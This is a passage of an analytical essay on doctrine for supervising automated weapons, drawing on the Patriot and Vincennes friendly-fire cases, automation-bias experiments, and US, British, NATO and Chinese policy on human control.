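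US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent, or one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The first rate helps a crew judge how far to trust an alarm, while the second sounds reassuring but is of little use to the crew. The Defense Science Board added that some 60 fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even very rare failures to kill someone.

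Several of Patriot's procedures made sense only under conditions that did not exist in Iraq. Crews had learned to engage early, which helps when a moment's delay may let a warhead through. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and so were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

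The rules also treated silence as a sign of hostility, which is reasonable only if friendly aircraft reliably answer. The Defense Science Board found that the main encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew were relying on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Better communications might have given them the code, and would have shown them more of the surrounding air traffic.

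The procedures still seem to have done the job they were written for. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth a probable success, and no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life. More human checking could have put that result at risk. But the board recommended more operator oversight and control because it expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. It also called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would make mistakes less likely without slowing crews down during a missile attack.

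### Hawley's research on Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Official boards had already investigated the two shootdowns, but Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train and operate.

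They found that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and operator training and the units' tactics, techniques and procedures never covered it. Instead, crews absorbed a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other air traffic had atrophied.

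Crews trained mainly by drilling fixed routines, and commanders took good performance in these drills as proof that the crews were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Personnel practices made the problem worse by putting inexperienced soldiers in key battery and battalion positions.

Hawley argues that supervision failed because automation turns operators into monitors, who have less to do from moment to moment and more indicators to watch. People are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. When it does happen, a monitor takes longer to work out what is going on than someone who had been controlling the system all along. Skills also fade with disuse. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require.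 By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision would consist of.

Hawley's work is a case study, so it can't separate the effect of automation from that of poor training or broken communications. Controlled experiments on automation bias can do that more cleanly. Hawley was also investigating a problem he had been warning the Army about for more than a decade. He had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's lead investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The paper's early date helps answer the charge of hindsight. Hawley claims only that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur. He says it is very weak at predicting how many there will be or when they will happen.

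The Army responded by developing new software and trying out a larger command post in the Patriot battalion, accepting that "two people inside a van" could no longer manage engagements alone. Hawley's team watched a unit train for the trial of these changes in 2005 and 2006. The training fell behind, and during the trial friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". An Army evaluation found that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

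Part of the reason was administrative. When a test exposed a fault in equipment, the programme manager had to submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored the work. Nobody had to do the same for a fault in training, doctrine or procedures. The evaluator decided it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible. It could tell them about a problem, but they didn't have to reply.

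Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of decisions to fire, and trainees practised situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

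### The Vincennes

Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, a ship's crew made a deadlier mistake despite having correct data. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis air-defence system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One sailor also linked it to a military IFF code, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian one. The captain approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

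The Navy's inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew reported. Equipment that works as designed can still contribute to a crew's mistake, for example when a display shows the right number but makes it easy to miss. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, separates crew error from equipment less sharply, and uses the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as cases in which flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to accidents.

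The Patriot operators accepted a wrong classification from their system, while the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from theirs. A rule that a person must approve every shot would not by itself have prevented either error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but they had no independent way to check the classification they relied on. Approval is useful when the person has other evidence and enough time to weigh it, so doctrine that borrows an approval step must also provide both.

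Hawley notes that specialists discussed the *Vincennes* shootdown widely, but that it appears nowhere in the documents he reviewed on how well Patriot suited its operators. Patriot's developers had borrowed from Safeguard, although the most relevant warning came from a Navy weapon.

### Does Aegis divide the work better?

Patriot and Aegis divide work between crew and machine differently. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it starts. Two people in the battery's van conducted engagements, with support from battalion headquarters if the link worked. On an Aegis ship, a much larger team works in a combat information centre, and the captain can use programmable engagement rules to choose in advance what the system may do by itself and against which kinds of target. Hawley observes that the Army's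 new command post resembled the Aegis centre.

Aegis crews are larger than Patriot crews and keep more control, but they can still make fatal mistakes. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, and more people died on Flight 655 than in all the Patriot incidents of 2003. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and the near miss to many problems, some of them systemic, and describes the strain that Red Sea deployments had put on ships' combat information centres.

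The Army's trial in 2005 and 2006, which put an Aegis-style command post into a Patriot battalion, is the nearest thing to a direct test of the idea. The old errors continued, but the soldiers were poorly prepared. The trial therefore shows that the arrangement isn't enough without training, but it doesn't show how well it would work with a proficient crew.

No one can compare the two records fairly without knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked, for how long, and how often its crew came close to firing. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. A cruiser's crew defends a moving ship that carries its own sensors and command team, and the crew may have longer to decide, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

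The 11 Patriot engagements are also a very small sample. If they were a random sample, which they were not, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that hit friendly aircraft would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The Defense Science Board admitted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its full report and those of the Army's boards are classified, so outsiders cannot even tell whether the crews who shot down White were tracking his aircraft or nothing at all.

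## How much should operators trust a weapon with no combat record?

Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their system more than its test record justified. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system when it is right. Trust calibration means matching reliance on a system to its reliability in the current conditions. This is harder with an untried weapon, because nobody has measured its reliability in combat and its operators will form an opinion of it anyway.

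### Over-trust, distrust and trust in one function

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People over-trust a system when they expect more of it than it can do. In one of the review's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automatic navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

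Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows changes in what the system can do. An operator's trust has poor resolution if it is almost equal for two classifiers when one is right 99 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. They also ask how specific the trust is. A pilot with specific trust might rely on a CCA to hold formation but check every target it proposes, and check more carefully when cloud covers the ground. A pilot who trusts "the CCA" as a whole may trust its target recognition because it holds formation well, which is no basis for that trust.

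People judge a system by what it has done, how it works and what its designers built it for. An untried weapon has little record to judge, and learned target recognition makes it hard to explain how the weapon works. The designers' purpose is easier to state. A crew who knew that Patriot's automatic logic came from a weapon built for nuclear war would have had a reason to question it over Iraq. But the research that Lee and See review suggests that trust based on only one of these is fragile.

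Operators also base their trust on older systems, usually without writing anything down. According to Lee and See, a person's initial trust depends on experience of similar situations, including second-hand accounts and even gossip. A crew that has fired a dependable missile for years may assume its autonomous successor is just as dependable, while a rumour about one failed trial may make another crew wary. Doctrine can at least specify which parts of the older record apply.

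Trust also differs from reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that other factors also affect. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it because the workload is too heavy to manage without it. A questionnaire can therefore measure a crew's trust accurately and still be a poor guide to what the crew will do.

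### The same classifier in two places

Suppose that software labels objects "hostile" or "non-hostile", and that it labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. A commander first uses it where 2 per cent of objects are hostile. Out of 1,000 objects, 20 are hostile, and the software labels 19 of them correctly. It also wrongly labels 49 of the other 980 "hostile", which is 5 per cent. So only 19 of its 68 "hostile" labels are correct, or about 28 per cent.

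The commander then moves the weapon to a stretch of front that civilians have left, where 90 per cent of objects are hostile. It flags as hostile 855 of the 900 hostile objects and 5 of the other 100. Over 99 per cent of its flags are correct, although the software is the same.

| Share of objects that are hostile | "Hostile" calls that are correct | "Non-hostile" calls that are correct |
|---|---|---|
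| 2% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 68% |

"Non-hostile" calls follow the reverse pattern. At the front, almost a third of them are wrong, because 45 of the 140 objects that the software calls non-hostile are actually hostile. Operators should be slow to accept a "non-hostile" call at the front and quick to doubt a "hostile" call at the other location.

The calculation is easier in odds. A "hostile" call multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 95/5, or 19, wherever the weapon is. Where 2 per cent of objects are hostile, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 38 to 98, which is the same 28 per cent. The call is strong evidence in both places, but the odds start much lower in the first because it has many more harmless objects for each hostile one.

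Trials can mislead a crew about how often a weapon's alarms are correct. If testers put equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects on a range, 95 per cent of the alarms will be correct. A crew that expects the same accuracy in an area where only 2 per cent of objects are hostile will be wrong about nearly three alarms in four. To make 95 per cent of the alarms correct there, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one harmless object in 20 to about one in 1,000.

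For an untried weapon, testers estimate the error rates and intelligence staff estimate the share of objects that are hostile. An enemy can make either estimate wrong, for instance by camouflaging vehicles or moving them among civilian traffic.

### What the experiments measured

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. After answering, they usually received advice from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task in 2022.

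On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets had scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so anyone using it to predict automation bias would have expected slightly more among the cadets.

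Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This result needs caution because the counts seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The percentages come from 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public ones, which is roughly every easier round in which participants received AI advice. Kahn and colleagues say that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

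Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they do not claim to have proved it. The academy selects its students as well as training them, the cadets were better at the task in practice (77 per cent correct against 52), and public exposure to AI grew in the three years between the two surveys. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The researchers want the experiment repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers.

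The experiment shows what people do with advice, which few surveys of attitudes can, but it shows little about how operators would treat advice over months on watch. Each participant saw ten pictures, and the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas the crew of a mature weapon may see thousands of correct classifications before the first serious mistake. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the system has raised no alarm.

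The evidence from more senior officers is about their attitudes. Paul Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The survey described a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. Across nine scenarios, Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much human control remained and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to run from 0 to 1.

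Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust, which averaged 0.59 for a system with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum. The difference between moderate and maximum is a little under half a point on the original scale. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, by 0.07, and they preferred systems that kept some human control. International regulation raised trust too. Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

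Lushenko varied the features at random, so he can tell which of them changed the ratings, but not whether an officer who gave a system 0.70 would let it fire. Officers were also told how precise the technology was, how many civilians it killed and how much it contributed to the mission, which nobody knows about an untried weapon. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming with machines. That is compatible with average ratings above the midpoint, since an officer can find a described system fairly trustworthy and still prefer not to depend on it.

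Danger may widen the gap between the two. Lushenko cites Macdonald and Schneider, who found in 2019 that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones when troops on the ground were under fire. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers judged military AI by broadly the same factors as the American officers in his own research. Most of the other evidence is American, and Lee and See warn that findings about trust in automation may need checking before anyone applies them in another culture.

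*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including China, Russia, France and Japan. When the advice came from an AI, the people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know.

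Given that pattern, a short introductory AI course might make operators more likely to defer to AI. The study only weakly supports this prediction, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, and its measures together explained very little of the variation in who switched their answers. Switching is also not always automation bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer on good advice is using the advice well.

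Flight tests can come closer to real conditions. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made pilots' trust an explicit aim of its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) recounts that eight companies built software agents for a tournament of simulated dogfights, and that in 2020 the winning agent beat an expert human pilot. The programme later moved to full-size aircraft in flight. The tournament result is evidence of the agent's skill at close-range manoeuvring. To learn whether a pilot's trust in the agent is well calibrated, researchers would have to compare the moments when the pilot takes back control with the moments when the agent is about to go wrong.

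Existing test records may offer an inexpensive way to study operators' trust in a weapon before it has seen combat. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), a Canadian study, used records of earlier flight tests to examine how the trust of the people involved changed over time. The aircraft was a two-seat light aeroplane that could fly itself from gate to gate, with a safety pilot aboard who could switch the autopilot off. Records of when pilots take over are better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire. But test crews know the aircraft is experimental and are watching for faults, so they are probably more alert than a squadron would be in its third year with it.

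### How doctrine can set trust

The simplest tool is a written statement of what the weapon does well and badly. A useful statement would give the share of "hostile" calls expected to be correct in each kind of area, the weather and clutter in which testers measured the errors, and the functions they have not tested. Describing the classifier above only as "95 per cent accurate" would be true but unhelpful.

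Operators do seem to act on such statements. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was "still undergoing testing". The matched public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. In the experiment, though, the advice was equally likely to be right under either description. The cadets could not have known that, and in service the description ought to be true. The result suggests that future officers will believe what they read about testing in a publication, so an overconfident sentence there could do real harm.

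Statements about testing are less effective at persuading sceptics. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people with below-average trust in AI, the description of the testing mattered less than their existing opinion of the technology. Sceptical operators may need to see the system work.

Crews also need to see the weapon fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is the best argument for putting failures into training, since crews who practice with a weapon that is always right learn to stop checking it. But they may also learn the wrong error rate. If the weapon errs once in 1,000 classifications and the simulator makes it err once in ten, some trainees will leave convinced that it is useless. Horowitz and Kahn note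 that people's distrust grows after they see a failure, even when the system is normally very reliable. Instructors can reduce this distrust by telling trainees the measured rate and explaining that the exercise exaggerates it.

Choosing naturally suspicious operators does not replace this training. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they see, though they say the idea needs more research.

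Confidence displays are meant to help operators adjust their trust from one moment to the next. If the software shows 95 per cent for one object and 60 for another, the operator knows which to check first. But the figures are accurate only if the display is set for the local share of hostile objects. Suppose engineers set it using trials with equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects. Where only 2 per cent of objects are hostile, one marked as 95 per cent likely to be hostile has only a 28 per cent chance of being so. The engineers can correct for this by entering the local share, but the figure on the screen then depends partly on an intelligence estimate that the operator cannot see.

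A further objection is that explanations and confidence figures can cause over-trust by making an answer look better supported than it is. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on other research, write that simplistic or cognitively demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. They say that designs work best when they prompt users to question an output and verify it independently. Their own participants saw no explanations, so they did not test this. The warning is plausible but has little direct support for weapons. A cautious designer could show the operator the sensor image and the features behind a classification before the confidence figure, so that the operator has something to check.

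Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports that the US Air Force wants its CCAs' software to explain its actions after a flight in language pilots use. That seems safer than an explanation during an engagement, because a crew on the ground has time to compare it with the recordings. Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, also writes that pilots at first wanted as much information and control as possible, but asked for less as they gained confidence through repetition, much of it in simulators. They may have been learning what they can safely ignore, but they could equally have been growing complacent, as the Patriot crews did. To find out which, trainers would have to introduce an unannounced fault and see whether the pilots with less information still caught it.

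Under graduated authority, a weapon may do harder things only after it has shown that it can do simpler ones. In AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen says that his experimental unit treats the software much like a student pilot. The software first has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, and the unit adds harder tasks as confidence grows. DARPA chose dogfighting for a similar reason. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), human pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as attacking air defences.

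This approach limits the harm from early mistakes and lets people outside the cockpit build trust. Jensen points out that in a formation of 150 aircraft, everyone has to believe that the autonomous ones will stay in their assigned airspace. However, the officers on the panel offered no measurements of trust, and the comparison with a student pilot is imperfect. When a student flies accurately and keeps clear of others, an instructor can infer something about the judgement and attention that later tasks will require. Software that stays accurately in its airspace may use entirely separate code to recognise targets, so its flying is not evidence of how well it recognises them. Doctrine that uses graduated authority should require evidence for each function before extending authority over it. It must also specify what happens to authority already granted when an update changes the software.

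Rules on when to override must account for both too much trust in the machine and too little. Kahn and colleagues class the *Vincennes* shootdown as algorithm aversion, the undue rejection of a machine's output. The label fits loosely, since the crew seem to have misread the data more than they doubted it, but an instruction to override the machine whenever a person disagrees would not have helped Flight 655.

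A better rule might be for the operator to override any "hostile" call that a second source does not confirm. Suppose the second source is also right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the first source's. If 2 per cent of objects are hostile, confirmation raises the chance that a "hostile" call is correct from 28 to 88 per cent. Confirmation adds much less if the second source shares the first one's faults, as the second Patriot battery probably did in 2003.

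The number of correct alarms lost to the rule also depends on the place. In the area where 2 per cent of objects are hostile, the rule would stop about 47 of the 49 false alarms and lose one correct alarm. At the front, where 90 per cent are hostile, it would stop all or nearly all of the 5 false alarms and lose about 43 correct ones. A commander under missile attack might reasonably reject the rule there, unless one of the five false alarms could be an airliner.

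## What human supervision and control must doctrine require?

An operator who rightly doubts a weapon needs both the authority and enough time to stop it. American policy leaves most of the details to doctrine writers. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

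The phrase dates from the original 2012 directive. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, comments on the 2023 revision, the first major update, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision was helpful because it clarified the process, with a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, and added no major new limits on developing these weapons. Human Rights Watch called it a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old text, including the clause on human judgement.

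The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that this excludes the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes abroad.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the limit is only as precise as the commander's stated intention. An order such as "Search the valley this morning" gives engineers and operators little to enforce. Doctrine can require the commander to give coordinates, a start time and an end time.

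The directive also means that doctrine for an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must be written before there are any operations to learn from, as there normally would be. Before the military puts such a weapon into operational use, senior officials must verify that its doctrine, training, and tactics, techniques and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as operational use.

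The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review such a weapon before formal development, joined by the under secretary for research, and again before fielding, joined by the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check, among other things, the limits on time and area, the risks to anyone who is not a target, the legal review and the plans for testing. A substantial change to an approved weapon can require both reviews again.

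Many weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from the rest of the directive. The table applies the exemptions to some simplified cases.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes on an aircraft the pilot has chosen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that automatically protects a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack | No | It defends a crewed platform against objects |
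| Supervised gun that automatically protects a deployed uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends an uncrewed platform against objects |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are objects |
| Loitering munition that looks for any tank of a given model | Yes | It chooses its own targets, and it is not a defensive weapon |
| Sentry gun that automatically fires at people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets |

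The loitering munition needs review because a model of tank is too broad to count as an operator-selected target. The directive accepts a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class or type. An operator can therefore select a column of ten tanks, but telling the weapon to find tanks leaves the selection to the weapon.

For some missiles, the classification depends on how crews use them. A missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics, techniques and procedures that make it as likely as possible that its seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. If a crew launches the same missile earlier, from farther away, into a busy shipping lane, the crew has dropped the procedure that justified the classification, even though the hardware is the same. The directive forbids combatant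 commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so a doctrine writer who loosens a firing procedure may create a need for senior review.

When there is an urgent military need, senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The requirement for human judgement is in a different part of the directive, and the waiver clause does not refer to it. But under a waiver, the reviewers would not check whether the weapon meets that requirement, even though pressure to use the weapon would be high.

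### Why a person need not approve each shot

None of these rules requires a human in the loop. The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, including ones that nobody supervises. Only an "operator-supervised" weapon must let a person step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Reviewers look for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" as well as in the weapon's design. A commander may therefore exercise judgement by choosing an area without civilians, setting a time limit and deciding to launch. The directive's ethical principles require the ability to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not require a person to watch every attack.

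Officials often describe American practice in stricter terms than the directive does. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. According to NDTV, the official also said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive and the statement could both be accurate, because the directive sets out what officials may approve and the statement describes what the department does. But a statement about current practice does not bind future commanders, and the official did not list which decisions count as "critical".

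The statement is also hard to reconcile with older defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode fires without anyone approving the shot. An official could reply that the gun's fixed tests of a target's speed and direction are not AI, or that a sailor made the critical decision by switching it on.

The phrase "in the loop" does not always mean that a person approves each engagement. The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". Under that description, someone who launches a munition for a two-hour search might be in the loop, even if the munition later picks a target that person has never seen. Doctrine should name the decision a person has to make instead of relying on the phrase.

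### What changed in 2026

The revised targeting doctrine suggests that the human role may shrink. Its chapter on the future says US forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI. As NDTV reported, the document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but provides neither those guidelines nor a rule for supervising an autonomous weapon.

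Directive 3000.09 is the obvious place to look for these requirements, but it is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by 2 December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

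The memorandum does not indicate whether the new directive will keep the clause on human judgement. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that standard. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so the public may never see all the rules.

Congress may write some of the requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with its own rules for these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It also goes into more detail than the directive. Weapons would have to:

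- allow human supervision and provide enough data for it
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

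These provisions are closer to requiring a human on the loop and still do not require a person to approve each shot. Read literally, they would rule out a munition like LOCAAS, which no operator could recall. But the committee broadly supports lethal autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, most of which comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

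The House draft would instead have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software that only advises a person, which Directive 3000.09 might not treat as a weapon.

Negotiators were still working on the final bill that autumn when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If negotiators drop the Senate's rules, Reed may have another chance. After the November elections, he was in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

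The Senate draft would also create a robotics command whose duties include developing doctrine. The Pentagon is already planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants partly operational by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners were due to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December 2026. Most of the deadlines she describes concern careers, legal authorities and choosing a commander.

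Putting the rules into effect may take longer than writing them. The current directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI pathway, a plan with 64 parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found 29 of them unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and they included early-stage projects and tools as well as weapons. Even so, a supervisor needs to know if a weapon's performance has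 declined since the tests, so someone has to collect that information.

### Britain, NATO and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement from Britain's Ministry of Defence, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where waiting for a person could make the defence too slow. In 2024 it followed the statement with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that turns the general principles into duties for the people who build and use these systems.

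The British and American positions are close. Britain's "context-appropriate" is as flexible as America's "appropriate", and neither government requires a person to approve every shot. One difference is that the American rules define which weapons they cover. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

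NATO's 2021 strategy for AI is more general. Its principle of "governability" calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy's principles apply to all military AI, so they don't settle who must approve an attack. Two allies could accept them and still give their operators different powers over the same weapon. A combined headquarters would have to check for such differences before it assigned one country's weapons to another country's supervisor.

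China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is much narrower. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no person controls it at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon with all five, and if the definition requires all five, any weapon with a working off switch falls outside it.

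Under the same Chinese paper, people must be able to suspend any acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. The American directive doesn't require this of every autonomous weapon. But the Chinese paper is a negotiating document and doesn't show what Chinese units tell their operators to do.

### "Meaningful human control" and its critics

Many campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. It wanted to rule out token control, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Article 36 says control depends on predictable technology, accurate information about the target and the surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and someone accountable for the result.

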